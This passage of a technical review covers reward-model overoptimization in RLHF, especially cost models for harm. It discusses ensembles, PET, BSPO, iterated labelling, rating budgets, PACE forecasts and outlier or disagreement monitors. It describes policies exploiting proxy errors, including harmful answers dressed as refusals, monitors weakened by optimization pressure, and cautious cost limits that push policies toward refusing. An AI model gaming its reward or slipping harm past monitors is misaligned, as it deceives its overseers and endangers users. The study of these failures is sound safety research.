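Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data and scored each response with all five. The proxies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layer and the order in which they saw the data. If r₁ to r₅ are the five rewards, the combined score was one of the following:

- the mean of the five;
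- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five;
- the mean minus w times the variance of the five, where w sets the penalty for disagreement.

A single proxy that badly overrates a response raises the mean of the proxies' scores, so the mean is not a cautious score. Using the worst score instead avoids this problem as long as at least one proxy does not overrate the response.

Their gold measure scored general quality. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling, all three combinations ended with higher gold scores than the average for the five proxies used singly, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% (70% in the abstract) with a quarter of the labels flipped. Percentages of a reward score depend on where its zero lies, so the shape of the curves is more informative. With noisy labels, the gold score still peaked and fell when the mean was optimized, but it did not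 fall with the two cautious combinations. The turning point therefore moved beyond 8.4 nats, where the experiment ended, and the curves don't show how far.

The cautious scores helped less under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the gold score still fell, though later and by less than with a single proxy. Adding a small penalty stopped the decline without visibly lowering the final gold score.

The variance of the five scores helps explain the difference between the mean and the cautious scores. When PPO optimized the mean, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones, so the policy was moving towards responses on which the proxies' scores differed more. With noisy labels and the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

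Ensembles also helped when Coste and colleagues used larger proxies or more data, so a developer can combine all three. An ensemble of four proxies did noticeably better than one of three, but adding a fifth helped little.

### The cautious score for a cost is the highest one

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models guards against rating a bad response too highly. With cost models, which score harm, the dangerous error is to rate a harmful response too low, so the cautious choice is the highest score, or the mean plus a multiple of the variance. A developer who copied the reward formula would always use the lowest harm estimate in the ensemble.

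The invented scores below show what the cautious versions gain and what they cost. Zero is the line between safe and unsafe.

| Response | Five proxy costs | Mean | Highest | Mean + 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | −4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Safe, useful answer to a sensitive question | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer that one model badly underrates | −9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
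| Harmful answer that all five underrate | −3, −3, −3, −3, −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Averaging the models' scores classifies every response as safe. Using the highest score instead flags the harmful answer that one model scored too low, but it also flags the useful answer as unsafe. The refusal's score stays low because the models agree about it.

Limiting the highest score from several cost models can make a policy refuse more requests. If five cost models make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of their scores is on average 1.16 points above the true cost. A limit of 0 on that score then works like a limit of −1.16 on the true cost. The cost models are likely to disagree most about careful answers to sensitive questions and least about refusals, so using the highest score adds more to the cost of careful answers. The Lagrange multiplier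 rises until the policy meets the stricter limit, and the policy can lower its average score most easily by refusing more requests. A developer could relax the limit by 1.16 points, but the highest score would still overstate the cost of careful answers more than that of refusals.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

No way of combining scores helps with the last row of the table, where all five models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that reward ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Dai, Chen and colleagues cite that paper for the explanation that all the models in an ensemble may overrate the same responses once the policy produces text unlike the training data. This is plausible for reward models that share a pretrained model and a set of labels and differ only in their random seeds.

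Dai, Chen and colleagues compared their own method with ensembles of four such proxies, again using a gold model for general quality. They report that policies trained against the ensembles still overoptimized. Policies trained with the variance penalty wrote answers close to the maximum permitted length, as ordinary PPO policies did, which suggests that all four proxies scored long answers too highly. Policies trained on the worst-case score wrote shorter answers.

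They also ran a smaller test in which GPT-4o, instead of a gold reward model, compared answers from different checkpoints. The proxy had 7 billion parameters and learned from UltraFeedback's own preference labels. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one proxy | 50.8% | 46.8% |
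| PPO with the worst case of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO, their own method | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Ordinary PPO had passed its turning point by step 158. The ensemble's result barely changed, so its turning point could have come before or after step 79. The win rates appear to come from about 250 prompts, which would make the sampling error roughly three percentage points. If so, BSPO's final lead is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but the small declines in the other two rows could be.

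The members of a cost ensemble should differ in more than their random seeds. Cost models built on different pretrained models, or fitted to labels from different groups of annotators, would probably share fewer errors. They would still miss any harm that all the annotators overlook.

### Training the reward model against its exploiter

Instead of combining several flawed proxies, one can look for the responses that a proxy overrates and lower their scores before policy training begins. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. They start from an ordinary reward model r and continue training it to minimize

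(average r of the best of n responses − average r of a reference policy's responses) + β · (loss on the labelled comparisons).

The best of n responses is the one with the highest r, so the bracket is large when r gives very high scores to something the policy can easily produce. Minimizing the bracket lowers those scores. The loss on the comparisons prevents r from marking down everything, because a response that annotators clearly preferred must still score higher than the one they rejected.

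In each step of the algorithm, the starting policy generates 64 responses to each prompt in a batch, the current reward model scores them, and an update lowers the top score relative to the reference. The labels should counteract this change if the response deserved its score, but not if the score was high only because of an error.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for both policy and reward. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the summaries against human-written ones, so the experiment measured general quality. The starting policy won 25.6% of these comparisons. The table gives the results after PPO.

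| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty left the policy far worse than before training. With the pessimistic reward model, the unpenalized policy moved 114 nats and still wrote better summaries than the penalized policy. Judging by these end points, PET seems to have delayed the turning point considerably.

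However, the four rows show only the end of each run. The pessimistic run's win rate may have peaked above 40.8% and begun to fall before training ended. Its policy also moved less far than the one that collapsed, so the table does not compare the two reward models at the same distance. The best results with and without PET are also practically the same. PET made the reward model safer to optimize without a penalty, but by this measure it did not produce better summaries than an ordinary reward model with a penalty. In direct comparisons with six other policies, the PET policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

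PET's corrections apparently still held at 114 nats from the starting policy, which is surprising because PET corrected errors much closer to it. By the best-of-n formula, the best of 64 responses is only about 3.2 nats from the policy that generated them. The paper's theorem does not explain this result, because it covers best-of-n policies and not PPO. It also assumes that the network can represent the true reward, and its bound depends on how well the labelled data cover the policy being evaluated.

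In the best-of-n runs, PET raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% at n = 16 and from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128. The ordinary reward model's win rate had not started to fall by n = 128, so these runs show a gain in quality but can't show whether PET postpones the turning point.

Applying PET to a cost model would need more than a change of sign. With only that change, the method would select the lowest-cost response among 64 and raise its cost. On a dangerous request, that response would often be a plain refusal, for which a low cost is correct. The labels would partly counteract this, but much of the training would still go toward pushing up the cost of refusals. It would make more sense to select the response with the highest R − λC, where R is the helpfulness reward and C is the cost. This would find answers that the two models score as both useful and safe, which are the answers that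 a policy trained under a cost limit would exploit.

### Staying where the reward model has data

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) changes how the policy learns from the proxy's scores, but not the scores themselves. Dai, Chen and colleagues designed it because proxies are much less accurate on responses unlike their training data. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but the proxy may be unreliable in some nearby regions and reliable in some distant ones. BSPO instead tries to identify directly where the proxy is reliable.

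1. The reward model gets a second output, which predicts the next token of the responses in its own training data. One network therefore gives both a reward and an estimate of how usual each token is.
2. During PPO, BSPO checks each token that the policy writes. If the estimated probability is below 1 in 10,000, the token counts as unsupported.
3. PPO uses a separate network, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. After an unsupported token, BSPO trains the critic to predict −15, which is lower than any reward the proxy gives. After any other token, the critic learns in the usual way.
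4. The policy learns to avoid tokens that lead to low predictions, and so it stays among responses that resemble the labelled ones.

Dai, Chen and colleagues prove that an idealized version improves at every step until it reaches the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens. They do not prove that the proxy is accurate for supported responses.

In the main experiment, which measured general quality, BSPO kept both proxy and gold reward rising until the end of training for all three proxy sizes, and reached the highest gold reward. With most of the other methods, including ordinary PPO, gold reward began to fall before the end. Because gold reward did not peak with BSPO, the experiment gives only a lower limit for its turning point, as with the ensembles. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the runs that overoptimized and stayed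 low with BSPO. This fits the explanation that leaving the data causes the decline, but BSPO penalizes those tokens directly, so a low count was expected.

With BSPO, the gold reward also kept rising at KL distances where it had already begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty, which suggests that distance from the starting model is a poor guide to where a proxy fails. When 15% of the labels were flipped, every method reached a lower gold reward, but BSPO still avoided the decline. BSPO worked with thresholds for an unsupported token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, but improved more slowly at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million.

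A harmful response can be close to the labelled data, because a cost model has to be trained on harmful responses. BSPO would therefore count their wording as supported and rely on the cost model's scores to separate harmful responses from safe ones. BSPO might be enough to handle strange text that no annotator saw. It would help less with an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous details, if the labelled data contained a few answers of that form and the cost model had scored them wrongly.

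### Fresh labels and the k-round formula

When a policy leaves the region its proxy knows, the developer can also label the new responses and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula for general quality to predict how much this should help. A single run that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL distance, reaches a gold score of d(α − β log d). Suppose the developer divides the same distance into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each. One round then contributes

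(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

and k rounds together give

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term, βd log k, is the gain over a single run, and it grows with the distance d and the logarithm of the number of rounds k. With the values from the earlier example, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single run peaks at d = 7.39 with a gold score of 1.48. Covering that distance in four rounds adds 0.2 × 7.39 × log 4, or 2.05, for a total of 3.53.

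The same formula gives the new turning point. Setting the slope to zero yields

d* = k · exp(α/β − 1),

so four rounds move the peak to four times the distance, or sixteen times the KL distance. α/β stays the same, and each round simply repeats the safe part of the first.

This depends on two assumptions, which Gao and colleagues state. The coefficients α and β must be the same in every round, and the distances d must add up from one round to the next. They expect the result to hold only up to some number of rounds. Otherwise, splitting a fixed distance into ever shorter rounds would raise the predicted score without limit, which cannot be right. New rounds also do not remove the loss that α captures, which Gao and colleagues attribute to noise in the proxy.

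### What four rounds did in practice

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. The gold model was the same as in the ensemble experiments, so the results again concern general quality. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy supplied the reward for 6,000 steps of PPO.

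Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and ended below zero. When each round's policy restarted from the original model, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at large distances. The improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four in every variant Wolf and colleagues tested.

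How a developer carries information from one round to the next made a large difference:

| Choice | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | train on all labels so far | the newest labels alone, or a sample of constant size, gave smaller gains |
| Policy at the start of a round | the original model | continuing from the last policy did worst; a blend of old and new weights improved slowly |
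| Reward | no clear winner with the smaller proxies | averaging the proxies or their weights did about as well as the newest proxy alone |

Taking the mean or the worst case of all proxies trained so far worked considerably better with 160-million-parameter proxies, and the results came close to those from pooling all labels.

A policy that overoptimized badly in one round was hard to repair in later ones. When training continued from the last policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although each new proxy had been trained on that policy's mistakes. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, which means that the policy's answers had become so uniform that further training had few alternatives to explore. Blending the weights did not repair the worst runs either.

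The experiment casts doubt on both assumptions behind βd log k, though it does not test the formula directly. In the best variant, the policy returns to its starting point every round, so its distances do not add up. Its gains come from better proxies, which means α or β must change between rounds. The variant in which distance does accumulate was the one that failed. The slowdown after three rounds is not evidence against the formula, because log k also grows more slowly with each round, rising by 0.69 from one round to two, 0.41 from two to three and 0.29 from three to four.

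Some of the benefit probably comes from having more labels rather than newer ones. Pooling gave the fourth proxy 4,000 comparisons, while the first had 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that proxies learned very little from fewer than about 2,000. The variant that used only the newest labels tests the effect of freshness better, because each of its proxies had 1,000 comparisons. It also avoided the collapse at large distances, so fresh labels help even when there aren't more of them, though less than fresh and old labels together.

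Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages. At large KL distances, the distributions moved apart again in every round, even when the averages looked close. For harm, comparing the distributions would be more important than comparing the averages.

Each round of Safe RLHF starts from the previous round's policy. Wolf and colleagues found this to be the worst choice in their experiment, yet human-judged harm fell with each round of Safe RLHF. The two results need not conflict, because Safe RLHF's rounds were short and its developers discarded checkpoints that looked overoptimized, so its policies may never have become hard to repair. Pooling labels across rounds is probably even more valuable for a cost model, because the later rounds contain so few harmful examples.

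### Safe/unsafe labels without rankings

The remedies so far try to stop a policy from exploiting the score, whereas *Certifiable Safe RLHF* changes how the score is made. It trains its cost model only on absolute safe/unsafe labels, so that rankings don't push the scores of safe responses above zero.

The paper's comparison with human experts gives this approach some support. Of 1,000 responses, the new model classified 786 as safe and the Safe RLHF cost model only 94. The Safe RLHF model must have rejected at least 628 responses that the experts labeled safe. The counts also imply that its labels matched the experts' on at most 36% of the responses, while the new model's matched on between 71% and 93%.

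The rankings may not explain all of this. The Safe RLHF loss also uses the safe/unsafe labels, and the first Safe RLHF cost model classified held-out responses well. It is also odd for a cost model to reject nine in ten responses from a policy trained to score well on such a model. The prompts may have been unusually hard, or the cost model may have come from a different round than the policy.

Whatever the cause, a cost model that rejects safe responses makes the limit too strict and encourages refusals. Overoptimization comes from the opposite error, in which harmful responses get costs that are too low. The two models' false-safe rates were close on this test. However, all 1,000 responses came from a policy trained against a different cost model, so the test does not show how the new model's errors would grow as a policy was optimized harder against it.

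The WildGuard classifier also judges each response by itself and needs no rankings, but during Lee and colleagues' first training run against it, the classifier missed a growing share of the remaining harm. Absolute labels may separate safe from harmful responses better at the start of training without keeping the score accurate as the model is optimized against it.

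## How can the gap be forecast or caught with few human ratings?

Human ratings are the best check on a cost model, but a trained policy rarely produces harmful responses, so measuring how often it does takes many ratings. Developers can reduce that number by choosing which responses people rate. They can also forecast the effect of training from ratings of the starting policy, or watch for warning signs that need no new ratings. However, forecasting has been tested on text quality rather than harm, and most of the evidence on warning signs concerns general preference.

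### What it costs to rate every checkpoint

Suppose 2% of responses are harmful at one checkpoint and 4% at a later one. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If people rate n separate responses from each checkpoint, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, 1.96 is the normal-distribution value for a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. Here that gives

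n = 7.84 · (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140.

Ten checkpoints would take 11,400 ratings, or 34,200 with three raters per response. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,820 ratings per checkpoint.

Rater errors further increase the number of ratings needed. If raters miss 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, they will report true harm rates of 2% and 4% as about 3.8% and 5.5%. The difference between the two rates is then smaller and the noise is larger, so the developer needs about 2,240 ratings per checkpoint.

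### Rating the same prompts each time

Some prompts draw harmful answers far more often than others, so part of the difference between two random samples comes from the prompts. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints removes that part. Let q₁ be the share of prompts with a harmful answer only at the earlier checkpoint, and q₂ the share with one only at the later checkpoint. The number of prompts needed is

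n = 7.84 · [ q₁ + q₂ − (q₂ − q₁)² ] / (q₂ − q₁)².

If half of the prompts that drew harmful answers earlier still do later, q₁ is 1%, q₂ is 3%, and about 780 prompts are enough. If all of them still do, the number falls to about 380. If harmful answers fall on the same prompts no more often than chance, the saving in prompts disappears.

Reusing a fixed set of prompts can bias the measured harm rate. If developers choose checkpoints or settings by their scores on these prompts, the harm rate on them will end up lower than the rate on other prompts. The set can also miss a kind of request on which the policy has become worse. Raters' standards may drift between sessions, which can bias comparisons between checkpoints. Mixing responses from several checkpoints in one batch, without telling raters which is which, helps prevent this bias.

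### Oversampling near the proxy's boundary

The proxy can score every response with very little compute, and people can use its scores to choose the responses that are most informative to rate. Suppose 10% of a checkpoint's responses have a proxy cost near zero, and 15.5% of these are harmful. The other 90% have clearly negative costs, and 0.5% of them are harmful. The overall harm rate is then 2%.

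With 500 ratings to spend, the most precise estimate comes from rating about 180 responses near the boundary and 320 from the rest. Say the raters find 28 harmful responses in the boundary group and 2 in the other. The raw share is 30 out of 500, or 6%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many borderline responses. Weighting each group by its real size corrects this:

0.1 · (28/180) + 0.9 · (2/320) ≈ 2.1%.

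This estimate is about as precise as one from 990 responses chosen at random.

An audit can miss harm in the group that the proxy scores as clearly safe. A developer who rated only the boundary group would count no harm elsewhere and estimate a rate of 1.6%. That estimate would stay low even if training had taught the policy to write harmful answers that the proxy scores as very low in harm, which is the failure the audit is meant to catch. Even 320 ratings from the clearly safe group have a 20% chance of including no harmful response, and each one they do include adds 0.28 percentage points to the estimate, five times as much as a harmful response near the boundary.

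The weights also have to come from the current checkpoint, because training changes how many responses lie near the boundary. As more harm moves into the apparently safe group, that group needs a larger share of the ratings, so a split that was efficient early in training can become inefficient.

### A forecast from ratings of the starting policy

All these schemes measure harm after training has changed the policy. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) propose a forecast that uses only ratings collected beforehand. They developed the method, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), for quality scores, where higher is better.

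PACE treats light optimization as an exponential reweighting of a fixed pool of responses. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(t·r), where r is the proxy score and t is the strength of optimization. This is the ideal policy under a KL penalty again, with t equal to 1/β. Let J be the human rating of a response, J̄ the average rating, and Z the proxy score after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a small KL distance d, the average human rating rises by approximately

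A√d + B·d, with

A = √2 · avg[ (J − J̄)·Z ],

B = avg[ (J − J̄)·Z² ] − ⅔ · avg[ (J − J̄)·Z ] · avg[ Z³ ].

A measures how strongly the human ratings rise with the proxy. B measures how the gain curves as optimization continues, and a negative B means the gain slows down. The Z³ term corrects for skew in the proxy scores, which changes how much KL distance a given amount of reweighting adds.

The formulas come from expanding the human rating and the KL distance for light reweighting. If s is t times the standard deviation of the proxy, the human rating rises by about avg[(J − J̄)Z]·s + ½·avg[(J − J̄)Z²]·s², and the KL distance is about ½s² + ⅓·avg[Z³]·s³. Solving the KL expression for s and substituting the result into the rating expression gives A and B.

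Here d is the KL distance, while Gao and colleagues use d for its square root. After adjusting for this difference in notation, PACE's curve has the same form as their best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. Gao and colleagues fitted their coefficients to finished experiments, whereas PACE estimates its coefficients before optimization starts.

### A small example with costs

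For harm, training favours low scores, so the signs change. Let G be gold cost and U the standardized proxy cost. The predicted change in average gold cost is

−a√d + b·d, with

a = √2 · avg[ (G − Ḡ)·U ],

b = avg[ (G − Ḡ)·U² ] − ⅔ · avg[ (G − Ḡ)·U ] · avg[ U³ ].

A positive b means that gold cost falls more and more slowly. Take five equally likely responses to one prompt, with invented scores:

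| Response | Proxy cost | Gold cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

The proxy is right about every response except the one it considers safest. The average gold cost is 0.3 and the proxy's standard deviation is √2. The proxy costs are symmetric, so the U³ term is zero, and the other averages give a = 1.4 and b = 0.3. At 0.10 nats the forecast is

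−1.4 · 0.316 + 0.3 · 0.10 ≈ −0.41,

which takes the average gold cost from 0.30 to −0.11. Exact reweighting also gives a change of −0.41, while the a term alone would predict −0.44.

The same curve is accurate at 0.10 nats but useless for predicting when gold cost will start to rise. The formula puts the lowest gold cost at (a/2b)², or 5.4 nats, with a value of −1.33. Both numbers are impossible, because no response has a gold cost below −1 and no reweighting of five equally likely responses can move further than log 5, or 1.6 nats. Gold cost actually reaches its lowest point, −0.55, at about 1 nat and then rises towards −0.5. Choi and colleagues also warn that a negative B signals slowing gains and does not predict an eventual decline.

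### How well the forecasts did

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on datasets in which several people had rated the same text. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, the WMT data contain machine translations, and OpenMEVA contains generated stories. In most tests, one person's rating served as the proxy and the average of the other ratings as the gold score. In another test, the proxy was GPT-4o's scores for the summaries. The researchers estimated A and B on 30% of the items, forecast the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives the average error at 0.10 nats. Each dataset has its own rating scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

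| Data and proxy | Actual gain | Error of A√d + B·d | Error of A√d alone | Error of a forecast from rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, human rater | 0.2147 | 0.0174 | 0.0310 | 0.0880 |
| SummEval, GPT-4o | 0.0680 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 | 0.1508 |
| WMT, human rater | 0.8524 | 0.0846 | 0.1298 | 0.6230 |
| OpenMEVA, human rater | 0.3327 | 0.0148 | 0.0162 | 0.0207 |

The full forecast was off by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. The poor results in the last column show that consistent raters do not guarantee a useful proxy. B improved the forecast on average, but on only 56% to 67% of the splits, depending on the distance tested. Isotonic regression, a standard method for fitting a rising curve, did about as well as PACE with the same ratings.

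These tests involved no training, so Choi and colleagues added a check with DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 968 pairs of responses ranked by one reward model, then scored the outcome with a different reward model, without human raters. At an average distance of 0.04 nats, the gain was 0.021, half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same distance. The errors they report imply an average forecast of about 0.038, which is close to the ideal gain but nearly twice the real one. The forecast was too high because DPO did not move the policy in the most efficient direction.

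### Why harm would be a harder test

PACE's main tests stop at 0.10 nats, and a few go to 0.20. By the best-of-n formula, keeping the better of two responses moves a policy 0.19 nats, and the PPO runs in which gold scores collapsed went tens or hundreds of nats further. PACE could therefore at most indicate whether the first small step against a cost model is likely to reduce harm.

Even that would take more ratings than the quality experiments suggest. Choi and colleagues give an example with 300 rated items, where rating each one again takes 300 more judgements. If 2% of responses are harmful, 300 items contain about six harmful ones, and the estimates of a and b depend heavily on those six. The estimate of B is also sensitive to extreme proxy scores. When the researchers gave such scores to 1% of the OpenMEVA items, the new estimates of B had no useful relation to the original ones. A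 cost model that badly underrates a few harmful responses would produce such scores.

PACE's main experiments reweight all items together, which can shift weight from one prompt to another. In a harm forecast, the cost model would then get credit for distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones, even though training changes only the responses. The DPO check avoids this by computing the coefficients separately for each prompt and averaging them. A harm forecast should do the same, using several rated responses to each prompt.

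### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model converts each response into an internal list of numbers before it computes a score. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a narrow layer called an information bottleneck. Training favours information in this layer that predicts people's preferences and penalizes other information about the text. The researchers found that, in this layer, responses from overoptimized policies often lie far from those of the starting policy.

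The Cluster Separation Index, a warning sign, groups the policy's responses into clusters. It measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting policy, multiplies that distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and adds up the results. In one run on helpfulness prompts with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

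Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the index with a simple percentage. They fit a normal distribution to the starting policy's responses in the bottleneck layer and compute, for each new response s,

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the starting responses. This squared distance takes into account that some directions vary more than others. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of starting responses should lie that far out. In runs with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The test prompts included Anthropic's harmlessness data.

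Neither set of curves shows that the warning comes before a fall in gold score. The 2024 run had no gold model. The 2025 experiments used GPT-4's win rate instead of a gold score, and with an ordinary reward model that rate also fell late in training. But Miao and colleagues say only that the percentage, which measures outliers, rises as they appear. They don't say whether it rises before the win rate falls. According to the 2024 paper, the monitoring also has some latency. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls such outliers early indicators of reward hacking, a stronger claim than these curves support.

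When measuring harm, the most likely cause of a false alarm is a policy that has learned to refuse. If the starting model answers most dangerous requests and the trained model declines them, the refusals may lie far from the starting responses even though harm has fallen. In both papers, the instructions given to GPT-4 for identifying overoptimized responses list excessive caution as a symptom, along with off-topic and repetitive text. An alarm may therefore reflect a real drop in quality without any rise in harm. Harmful answers could also go undetected if they resemble the starting model's usual answers, because they would not be outliers.

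The method also needs a reward model with a bottleneck. Miao and colleagues found only a weak link between outliers and overoptimization in ordinary reward models. A developer using Safe RLHF would have to use harm labels to train a second model that has a bottleneck. The developer could then use this second model to monitor a policy trained against the ordinary cost model.

### Disagreement with another model

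When a proxy and another model disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong. The other model can be the starting policy itself. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, sample several responses to a prompt and compare each one's proxy reward with the probability that the starting policy gives it. Their conflict score is

| z(reward) − z(log-probability) |,

where z subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation over the responses to that prompt. They also count how often the two models put a pair of responses in the same order.

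The safety experiment used the Safe RLHF data, with a starting policy and a proxy trained on mostly different categories of harm. In one example, a user wanted to hide the disposal of toxic chemicals, a category that neither model had seen in training. The policy gave a harmful answer a low probability, but the proxy gave it a high reward. This disagreement would have flagged the answer for a human to check.

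Liu and colleagues then collected new labels for the responses with the most conflict, retrained the proxy, and trained the policy against it. They used the unified cost model from Safe RLHF as the gold cost model. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the labeller. The threshold is the conflict score above which they selected prompts. The random runs used the same number of responses as the matching conflict runs. The last column gives the conflict between the finished policy and the gold cost model.

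| Responses chosen for new labels | Threshold | Gold cost | Conflict after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original proxy | – | 3.92 | 1.11 |
| High conflict | 1.4 | 1.31 | 0.0041 |
| High conflict | 1.5 | 1.21 | 0.067 |
| High conflict | 1.6 | −3.53 | 0.35 |
| Random | 1.6 | −1.46 | 1.41 |

The three high-conflict runs show how rising conflict can be a false alarm about harm. As the threshold rose, conflict increased but gold cost fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that once a model is mostly safe, the remaining disagreements concern subtle, low-stakes differences. The random run is an even clearer case, with more conflict than the original policy but a much lower gold cost. Length may cause further false alarms because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long, careful refusal can have a very low probability.

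All these figures describe finished policies, so they cannot show whether disagreement rises before gold cost does. Coste and colleagues found a similar signal for general quality, with variance growing within their ensembles, but the overall increase they report does not establish the order of events either. The evidence better supports using disagreement to choose which responses people should label. At each threshold, labelling high-conflict responses led to a lower gold cost than labelling the same number at random. Estimating the harm rate from such a sample would still require the weighting described above.

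### Keeping the warning sign out of training

Goodhart's law applies to warning signs too. Wang and colleagues note that developers often use them to stop training early or add them to the training loss, which puts them under optimization pressure. The 2025 work on InfoRM includes such a penalty on D. The resulting policies won comparisons judged by GPT-4, so the penalty seems to help. But a low share of outliers in those runs is partly a direct result of the penalty, so it is weaker evidence of whether the policy has found other errors to exploit.

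Wang and colleagues also describe tracking the size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which reportedly drops when the policy starts to ignore the user's request. They describe another test that changes either the formatting or the meaning of responses and compares how much each change moves the reward. A cost model that reacts strongly to an added apology but hardly at all to an added dangerous instruction would fail this test before training begins.

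A developer can use any of these signals to decide when to pay for human ratings. After an alarm, raters would compare the current checkpoint with an earlier one on the same prompts, about 780 of them in the example above. Raters should also make some comparisons on a fixed schedule, to catch errors that the cost model and the monitor share.
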